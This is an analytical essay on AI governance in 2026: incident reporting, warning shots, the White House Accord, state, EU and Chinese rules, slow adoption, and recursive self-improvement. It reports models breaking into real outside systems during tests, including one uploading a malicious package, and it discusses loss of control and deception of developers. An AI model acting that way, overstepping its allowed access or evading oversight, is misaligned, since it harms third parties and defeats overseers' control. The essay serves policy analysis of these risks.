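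The response to chatbots has been faster, probably because the most serious cases have a named victim, a record of the conversation and a company to sue. Most of the harm may be less obvious. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these risk factors, and nobody can tell from a single conversation whether the person would have come to harm without ChatGPT.

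Gomez and colleagues call this kind of harm a "standing condition" because it has no clear beginning or end. Laws that require companies to report separate incidents can miss it entirely. Banks handle a similar problem by tracking their fraud losses and raising an alert when they exceed an agreed level. AI companies could do the same with signs of distress among their users, but they would first have to agree on what to count.

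### Tests that reached the outside world

Some incidents in 2026 were much closer to a loss of control. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

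Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The company found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

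These cases meet all five conditions. The companies knew which models were responsible and could stop them, the damage was limited, and similar failures happened at several companies within months. OpenAI and Anthropic responded with the pauses and staff transfers described earlier, but OpenAI's first repairs did not prevent a second escape.

Officials responded partly through the courts. The states' complaints cite OpenAI's admissions about the attack on Hugging Face, and Iowa added a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents. Fortune covered the suits in *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Iowa sued about three months after the attack, which is fast for a government. If it wins, companies will have a financial reason to isolate their tests properly. But better isolation would not change the recklessness that Anthropic found in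 its models.

### Would a disaster stop AI research?

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a major warning shot would bring AI research close to a halt. It replies to people who pointed out that Covid-19 had killed millions without making governments take pandemics seriously.

The post's explanation is that people saw Covid as a natural disaster, so they had no company to blame. A better comparison, according to the post, is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The accident was not proven to have killed anyone, yet the post says it led to regulation so heavy that new American reactors became uneconomic. The post predicts that if the press could blame millions of deaths on a large technology company, politicians would compete to condemn it and impose severe restrictions, even clumsy ones.

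Three Mile Island is a weaker example than it looks. Birkland found that the accident had "less concrete results" than the *Exxon Valdez* spill, because nuclear politics was already highly polarised. American utilities had also been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s, so the accident can't explain the whole decline. The point about blame is more convincing, and it fits the contrast between self-driving cars and deepfakes.

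Rob Bensinger, whose case for pessimism rests mainly on technical problems, thought the post's title was too confident. He argued in the discussion that a warning shot could plausibly lengthen or shorten the time until AGI. He was more sure that a warning shot would not take civilisation from "massively failing" at alignment to handling it reasonably well, unless civilisation was already close to succeeding.

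The most helpful warning shot he could imagine was an accident with a narrow AI system, one built for a limited task, 20 to 40 years before AGI. Such an accident might delay AI by about five years and persuade more serious technical people to discuss the dangers. He didn't expect this to happen, partly because he doubted that AGI was 20 years away.

Other readers described how a strong reaction could still go wrong. Congress might accidentally ban promising approaches to safety, or restrict the public while military projects continued. Research might move to other countries or become secret. People might not agree that AI was responsible. One reader imagined a nuclear warhead exploding in a city, with some experts blaming an AI and others blaming hackers, terrorists or an accident. In this scenario, the explosion would no longer be in the news by the time the evidence pointed to AI.

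The post and Bensinger disagree less than they seem to. The post predicts that governments would slow research but accepts that "we might still fail", while Bensinger mainly doubts that slower research would be enough. The post also says its own scenario is unlikely, because a misaligned AI capable of such a disaster could probably kill everyone. If so, a useful warning shot may never come.

Even if a disaster does lead to regulation, timing matters. In the scenario behind Gan's model, the AI race takes 18 months. If a disaster happened after six months and Congress acted as fast as it did in 1938, the law would pass with about three and a half months left in the race. A regulator that acted as fast as the SEC did in 2010 would have almost eleven months left. Governments can therefore gain a lot of time by preparing powers and remedies before anything goes wrong.

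### When fixing small faults may be dangerous

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, ask readers to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so giving it to her will only make the fall worse. They make a parallel argument about AI:

1. A safety failure will happen at some point.
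2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure, so AI will probably be more powerful when it happens.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make the outcome worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present an argument that people should not make AI safer. They treat it as a puzzle, because the conclusion is hard to believe but they find the argument surprisingly difficult to refute. They define a failure as an event that kills at least 10,000 people.

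They support the first premise by arguing that safety would have to become almost perfect as AI's power grew. Safety requires precision and depends on programmers, regulators and other people who make mistakes, while a powerful system can do great damage at random. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, danger would sometimes get ahead temporarily.

Market pressure could delay regulation that follows harm. According to the commercial argument, companies will fix the faults their customers notice. If they fix those but leave rarer, more serious ones, AI will build up a good safety record while it becomes more powerful. Legislators would then have no small disaster to respond to, and the first disaster might be too large to recover from.

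However, the argument covers only the first failure. AI development continues after a failure unless people decide to stop it, whereas the climber's fall ends her climb. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this problem with a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Saving the village means that the first successful attack is much larger, but it is clearly right if the attacks on the town and city will happen anyway.

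They reply that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. In terms of lives alone, losing the village would be the lesser evil only if it had more than about a 7% chance of saving the town (2,000 ÷ 30,000). The argument against safety therefore depends on small disasters changing what people do later, so someone who doubts that governments learn from disasters has little reason to accept it. Anyone who relies on regulation after harm has to take it seriously.

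Cappelen and colleagues also consider the opposite possibility, that a larger first failure would teach people more and might even persuade them to stop building AI. They call that hope "somewhat naive" but admit they have no decisive argument against it.

The argument is weakest against measures that remove the cause of a failure or limit its damage. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab one if she fell. The argument is stronger against superficial repairs, such as training a model to avoid only the lies that its developers can detect. A company can also repair a fault and publish what went wrong, so people can learn from the fault without leaving it in place.

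### Learning without a disaster

Other industries routinely learn from near misses. Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules require investigators to examine them without assigning blame, and that banks use them to estimate risk. Countries must report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization.

People can learn even earlier from experiments. A few simple tests on animals would have shown that the 1937 elixir was deadly, and medical journals had already reported that its solvent could damage the kidneys. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that policymakers should use evidence from simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), as well as from harm that has already happened. The experiments on cheating described earlier and the break-ins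 of 2026 are evidence of this kind.

A laboratory result seldom causes the kind of public outrage that moved Congress to act in 1938, and companies can dismiss it as artificial. But the flurry of government activity in 2023 came before AI had done much harm, so governments do not always need a disaster to act.

The rules on reporting mostly apply only after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues examined the EU AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Under SB 53, a company whose model weights are stolen has to report a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage. They found that SB 53 requires a report without confirmed harm in only one case, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Anthropic found no concealment in its four break-ins, so those incidents might not have met even that condition.

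Gomez and colleagues propose that some events should always trigger an immediate report, including the theft of a model's weights, a developer's loss of control over a model, and a model's help with biological or nuclear weapons. They also propose assessing small incidents with the same cause together, as EU rules already require of financial firms.

Companies may resist such reporting if it exposes them to lawsuits. The states' use of OpenAI's own admissions gives every AI company a reason to disclose less. Legislators could follow aviation's example and keep near-miss reports out of court, but this would make it harder to hold a careless company liable. Weil's proposal for punitive damages depends on that liability.

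## How governments have acted on AI while competing with each other

Settling that conflict between disclosure and liability would take legislation, and governments have often preferred easier measures. They can issue non-binding statements or ask companies for promises that only public opinion enforces. They can also impose duties and fine companies that neglect them. A determined developer may go ahead despite all of these, unless the government also has the power to stop it from training, using or selling a particular model.

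In November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable AI models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration did not require them to take any specific action. At another summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement.

### Washington's orders and promises

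President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and to share the results of their safety tests. The order gave officials no new power to stop such a model. Because it depended on the president's signature alone, President Trump could revoke it himself, and he did so on his first day in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Three days later Trump signed an order titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, 2026).

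Some of Biden's other AI work was less vulnerable to a change of president. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) reported more than 200 new government hires for AI work. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also covered safety to some extent. It set out to remove regulations and to consider each state's "AI climate" when awarding federal money, but it also prioritized model testing and biosecurity, according to *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

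In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to design a framework by 1 August for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. They finished on time, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the White House would not say whether it planned to publish the framework, and that the leading companies had not seen the details before officials briefed them. A company that missed the briefing would have had to decide whether to take part without being able to read the framework.

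### The White House Accord

The summer's break-ins led to a more public agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred term for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The company leaders were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia.

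The text fills about a page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that it does not hack into systems or reach them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company repairs the faults they reveal.
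3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and sees that the repairs happen.

This structure would make it harder for executives to set aside warnings from staff, because the staff would also report to an independent committee of the board. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had set aside staff warnings about security months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

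However, none of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop. The White House also announced no way to enforce the commitments, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called them "morally binding" and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

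*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated its goal as achieved. Meta's signature suggests that the terms were undemanding. In 2025 Meta had refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is also voluntary but much more detailed, saying that it created legal uncertainty.

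### Trump's change of tone

Two weeks before the signing, Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

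Trump moved from "hoax" to "guardrails" in two months, a considerable shift that supports Barnett's forecast that politicians will not ignore the subject. But he opposed binding federal rules in September and still opposed them in November. He now seems more willing to say the danger exists, without having accepted that the government should be able to overrule a company about it.

The Super Intelligence Force could be more than a gesture. Its members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due in late January or February 2027. When it started work, it told AI companies to report incidents and warned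 that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

It is unclear what the Force could do to a company that ignored this warning. Trump announced it without saying what powers it would have (The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026)), and preventing "overregulation" was part of its purpose from the beginning (Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026)).

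Clayton may also let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers belong to a self-regulatory organisation that can fine or expel them, and an expelled firm loses most of its business. The SEC, which Clayton chaired from 2017 to 2020, supervises that organisation and has to approve its rules. An AI version would be a serious institution if it had similar powers, but it would add little to the accord if it had no supervisor and couldn't expel anyone.

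### California and New York

Because there is no federal law, the binding duties on AI companies in the United States come from states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which is unusual because most AI laws apply only once a company offers a product. A violation can cost up to $1 million, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions.

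New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an office to oversee them.

Neither California nor New York can order a company to stop using a model, but both came close to limiting releases. A 2024 Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban on releases in 2025, but the version the governor finally agreed to left it out. Legislators in both states were therefore willing to restrict dangerous models before any disaster, but the governors worried more about losing the industry and did not agree to the restrictions.

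The White House has proposed overriding state AI laws without creating a federal regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. Congress has not enacted the proposal. If Congress enacted it without adding federal duties, AI companies could have fewer obligations than they do now.

### What applies in Europe

The EU AI Act has gone furthest in regulating the models themselves. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

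In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The EU therefore has the power that American authorities lack, but it has not yet used it against a frontier model.

The EU has delayed other parts of the law. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, were due to start in August 2026, but legislators postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. They did this partly because the technical standards were not ready and partly because they feared European firms would fall behind. The delay has little effect on the risk of losing control of AI, because the rules for the most capable models stayed in place.

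The law's limited coverage matters more. The law applies to models that companies put on the European market, and it exempts research and testing before then. It would largely not cover a Californian company that used a dangerous model only on its own servers, to build the next one.

### What applies in China

China also requires checks before release. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Many of the requirements concern political content, and the rules exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public. However, a voluntary framework from September 2025 lists loss of human control as a risk.

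On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but does not cover foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

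An export licence can keep AI models from foreign competitors as well as foreign criminals, so it is unclear from the proposal whether competition or safety matters more. Either way, the licence would not require a Chinese developer to slow down at home.

| Measure | Type | Can officials use it to stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Statement | No |
| Biden's executive order, 2023–2025 | Binding duty to report, since revoked | No |
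| White House Accord, September 2026 | Voluntary promise | No |
| California's SB 53, in force | Binding duty to publish and report | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Binding duty to publish and report | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models, in force | Binding duties with large fines | Yes, on the European market |
| China's generative AI rules, in force | Binding duties before release | Yes, for services to the Chinese public |
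| China's export controls, proposed October 2026 | Licences, once final | Only its export |

### Nuclear power or nuclear weapons

Trump's condition that guardrails must not leave America far behind China raises the obvious worry about all these measures. If each government fears that the other will get ahead, both may choose not to restrict their companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the harm from a careless company's accidents can fall on other people, while a careless country mostly harms itself. If a government lets hospitals adopt unreliable AI, patients in that country suffer. Countries therefore have no simple reason to compete by lowering their standards.

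Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is the right comparison for accidents with civilian AI. States raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no equivalent race to build nuclear power stations. People who lived near the stations feared accidents, and the backlash in many countries is generally thought to have held the industry back severely. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their argument, though they agree that it is a concern.

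The legislative record gives the theory some support. American states considered about 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens, despite loud talk about a race with China. China regulates chatbots more strictly than the United States does. Governments have also tended to regulate what hurts them at home, as the theory predicts. China's strictest rules protect the state from unwelcome speech, and American states have concentrated on chatbots and automated decisions.

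But the comparison depends on the harm staying in one country, and even with nuclear power it did not always stay there. Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident reached Wales, where some farmers faced restrictions on selling sheep until 2012. An AI that escaped its developer's control could cross a border much faster. When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, programmers in any country could have downloaded it.

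A government has less reason to pay for safety when much of the harm would fall on other countries. Suppose a safety measure would cost the United States $50 billion and prevent $500 billion of expected damage. The measure is clearly worthwhile if all the damage would fall on Americans. But if the damage would be spread evenly across the world's population, Americans would suffer only about 4% of it, or $20 billion, and a government that counted only their losses would reject the measure. The same externality makes companies underinvest in safety. A government still has a strong reason to prevent extinction, which would kill all its own citizens, but only if it thinks its restraint would make a difference.

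Leaders may also accept harm to their own people for strategic advantage. The Soviet Union did so in its rush to make plutonium for its first bombs. The Mayak plant in the Urals poured radioactive waste into a river that villagers drank from, and the explosion of a waste tank there in 1957 eventually forced about 10,000 people to leave their homes. The damage was almost entirely local, and the government went on producing plutonium. Local harm restrained states much less when they sought military power than when they sought cheaper electricity.

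Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that policymakers in a great-power conflict might make this choice. In April 2025 they saw no sign of it, because America and China were competing to develop models, and neither was rushing to adopt AI haphazardly. This answers the worry about unreliable AI in hospitals but not the worry about misalignment, since they concede there is a race in development, and the break-ins of 2026 happened while companies were testing models. The better comparison may therefore change with the stage, with nuclear power fitting civilian uses and something closer to nuclear weapons fitting the most capable models, which militaries and intelligence agencies also want.

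Rival states could still agree on limits if each could check that the other was complying. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Daws reports that Vinh Nguyen at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has put dialogue with China among the priorities for the Super Intelligence Force. The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk but have not agreed on any limits.

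### The case against emergency powers

If ordinary lawmaking is too slow, a president could act alone. Narayanan and Kapoor argued against this in a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had suggested that AI's unpredictable dangers might justify "extraordinary" regulation, including bans on selling some products.

In their definition, an intervention is more extraordinary if it is based on harm that has not yet happened, restricts people who would not cause the harm themselves, or bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations and executive orders. An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

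Narayanan and Kapoor have two main objections to nonproliferation measures, which limit who can build or obtain a dangerous capability. The first is that such limits would be hard to enforce for AI. Enforcing them for nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and was possible only because bombs need enriched uranium. They see no such bottleneck for AI, because the techniques are well known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. If nonproliferation would delay the spread of a capability by only a few months, they would rather put the effort into resilience, which is a society's capacity to withstand harm, recover and adapt.

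The second objection is that the demands would grow. A government trying to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to license models, then restrict downloadable ones, and perhaps limit where researchers could work. Those who raise this objection cite the 1990s, when the American government restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

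A recent case supports distrust of executive power. Early in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that endanger national security, after the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government showed that it could put severe pressure on a frontier AI company, but it used that pressure to try to loosen restrictions on AI.

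Narayanan and Kapoor's practical objection is less convincing for misalignment than for misuse. A criminal can wait a few months for a downloadable model, but the first system capable of escaping human control would probably appear inside one of a few companies, where an official could find it. There may also be a bottleneck in the supply chain for advanced chips, which is concentrated. Narayanan and Kapoor accept export controls on chips as a modest measure but think these controls do little to keep capabilities from spreading.

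Their definition also leaves more room for strong action than their conclusion suggests. If Congress passed a law letting an agency halt a model that had already broken into outside systems, that law would have none of the three features. The agency would act after the harm had happened, its order would fall on the company responsible, and its power would come from normal lawmaking.

Normal lawmaking has not produced much. Narayanan and Kapoor call the American government's record on resilience "underwhelming" and blame vetoes and procedures that have accumulated over decades. They agree with people who fear catastrophe on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, but they had yet to see concrete federal action in these areas. They wrote before the June order and the September accord, which covers auditing only as a promise.

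This admission damages the argument that institutions will prevent an AI catastrophe, because it comes from two of the argument's ablest defenders. Their preferred defence needs many agencies to cooperate, legislate and spend money for years. They warn that governments that fail to do so may be forced into the extraordinary measures both authors oppose.

### How governments measure up to the six conditions

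| Condition | Met in December 2026? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| They notice the danger | Partly | Governments know about the break-ins of 2026, but mostly because companies disclosed them |
| They agree that it is real | Partly | Many accept it in principle, while the American president called it a hoax in September |
| They want to act despite rivals | Partly | Europe kept its duties on the most capable models, but Washington opposes binding rules |
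| They are able to act | In part of the world, for released models | Europe and China can withdraw a model from their own markets, and no American agency has a standing power to halt one |
| They act in time | Unknown | Lifland and his colleagues expect AI that can replace the best AI researchers during 2027 |
| The measure works | Untested | No government has yet stopped a frontier model because it was misaligned |

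Legislators could change the fourth condition more directly than the others. The United States matters most because many of the leading companies work there, but Congress shows little sign of changing this condition. According to Duball, Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, told reporters in September that advances in technology had "rendered obsolete" the House's earlier proposals on AI, and that consensus was "elusive".

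## Whether slow adoption gives society time to adapt

A slow legislature may still act in time if AI changes society even more slowly. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. They argue that organisations take that long to put a new technology to real use, however fast the technology improves.

### From invention to diffusion

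They divide the path from a laboratory result to a changed society into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or a firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of that use, which may require firms to reorganise and legislators to change the law. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives an example and a measure for each stage.

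| Stage | Example | What slows it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Limited computing power, and researchers crowding around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Unreliable results, and knowledge that nobody has written down | Studies of how much a product helps professionals |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning new skills and changing habits | Surveys |
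| Diffusion | Products personalised for each user | Reorganising firms, changing laws and satisfying regulators | Economic statistics |

Innovation is slow when mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after only a few hours of playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar feedback loop, in which better software let the cars drive in harder conditions and collect better data. This took more than twenty years because nobody could let an unreliable car practise freely among pedestrians.

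Hospitals have also learned to be cautious about predictive software. The software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors already suspected. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

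The standard example of slow diffusion is the electric factory. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that the productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor, left everything else where it was, and gained little. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around the flow of production. This required new buildings, different training and more autonomy for workers, and firms had to experiment to find out what worked.

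### How much people use AI in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay used American survey figures from August 2024, when about 40% of adults used generative AI but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Later releases from the same survey raised the figures for that period to 45% of adults and about 4% of hours.

Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), by the economists who run the survey, reports that by May 2026, 62% of adults used AI and 45% of workers used it for their jobs. In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* adds figures in hours.

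Other surveys find a similar gap between how many people use AI and how much they use it. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 38,375 American adults, and *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports on a European Central Bank survey.

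| Group | How many use AI | How much they use it |
|---|---|---|
| US workers, spring 2026 (Equitable Growth, The FRED Blog) | 45% for their jobs | AI assists with 6.3% of work hours and saves 2.2% |
| US workers, summer 2026 (Lazer and colleagues) | 45% at least monthly | 9% of workers account for more than half of the hours saved |
| Euro area workers, published November 2026 (Business Quarter) | 44% at least weekly | About 18% daily |
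| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, published February 2026 (Yotzov and colleagues) | 69% of firms | Executives average 1.5 hours a week |

Nine in ten of the executives said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years, as we would expect from the history of factory electrification.

The share of American work hours that AI assists with rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in less than two years. It will reach 50% in about 35 years if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, but in a little over eight years if it keeps growing by about 28% a year. Workers who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, which favours the faster estimate.

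The surveys also support the claim that high stakes slow adoption. Based on what the job involves, researchers had predicted that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI, but only 16.8% do. Equitable Growth points to privacy rules and the consequences of errors. Laundry and dry-cleaning workers, whose mistakes are less serious, use AI at about twice the predicted rate.

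All these figures are based on human working hours, so they could leave out a large part of AI's work if agents increasingly carry out long tasks while nobody is watching.

### From slow use to slow harm

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", which gives people many opportunities to shape the results. As an argument that society will have time, it has four steps:

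1. AI does serious harm only through its use in important tasks.
2. Such use spreads slowly, over years or decades.
3. Serious harm will therefore grow slowly.
4. Slow harm gives people time to notice it and adapt.

The argument doesn't require AI itself to improve slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor told readers not to accept or reject their view because a new model was a disappointment or a breakthrough. AI's rapid progress in 2026 therefore doesn't refute them. The surveys mostly support the second step.

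They do accept that getting access to a new technology no longer delays adoption as it once did. In the 1990s, people had to wait for computers to become affordable before they could get the internet at home, and by then many had learned to use it at work or at a friend's house. A new AI model can reach hundreds of millions of people on the day of its release. But people don't necessarily use what they have access to. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

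The first step is much weaker than the second. It holds for an unreliable diagnostic tool, which harms more patients as more hospitals buy it, but not for a weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in their 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute: "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers does not have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. For misuse, their argument depends instead on the balance between attackers and defenders, and on how well society prepares.

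That balance has shifted suddenly before. Defenders had seen nothing like the first computer worms that spread across the internet, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. People responded by paying researchers to report flaws, testing software automatically and distributing repairs faster, rather than by restricting access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that resilience works, though they admit that the transition was painful and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now.

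A society that adopts AI slowly has more time before it depends on AI, but it may be less prepared for people who adopt it quickly. The habits and procedures that delay a hospital's use of AI for diagnosis also delay its use of AI for defence. If criminals can use a new hacking tool after six months and the hospital needs two years to strengthen its systems, it is exposed for eighteen months.

### AI that never leaves the company

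A misaligned model may not need wide adoption to be dangerous either. The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, and if a company runs its most capable models internally, one of them could cause a catastrophe before any customer has used it.

Internal use matters most when the model's job is to improve AI. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that, according to Anthropic, Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code by May. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with coding, though with substantial uncertainty. On those figures, Anthropic would have progressed only about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help. Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, because competitors might learn from it.

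This change would hardly show up in national surveys. If AI took over all the work of 10,000 researchers at American AI companies, the share of American work hours that AI assists with would rise by less than 0.01 percentage points.

In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that each frontier company's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as AI systems joined the human staff. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to automate AI research from end to end. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he wrote that he is "not sure society is ready" for the changes this implies. Both sources have reasons to think AI important, and Clark's company sells it, but his worry does not help sales. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also warns that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems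 build their own successors, might increase the risk of losing control.

In a September 2026 note answering this kind of prediction, Narayanan distinguishes between handing a task to AI, automating the task, automating the whole research process, making faster progress, achieving recursive self-improvement, and causing an intelligence explosion. Each can happen without the next. AI now writes nearly all the code in many software teams, but those teams still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. Automating research could likewise speed up progress less than expected, especially if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas. Anthropic's own chart of its research showed 0% at the highest level of automation.

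He also expects limits from outside the laboratory. Testing a drug or an economic policy takes time because it involves real people, and societies will not let AI companies experiment on them freely. An AI can't remove that limit by making itself smarter. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff.

These limits are convincing for medicine and economic policy, but much less so for AI research. In Narayanan and Kapoor's own comparison, AI progressed quickly at chess because a computer could simulate the game and losing did no harm, but slowly at driving because errors killed people. Much AI research is closer to chess, because an agent can change a program, run it in a data centre and measure the result without involving the public. Shortages of chips and the length of large experiments will still slow this research,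 and nobody knows by how much. Breaking into computers is also closer to chess, because an attacker can practise on a private copy of the software.

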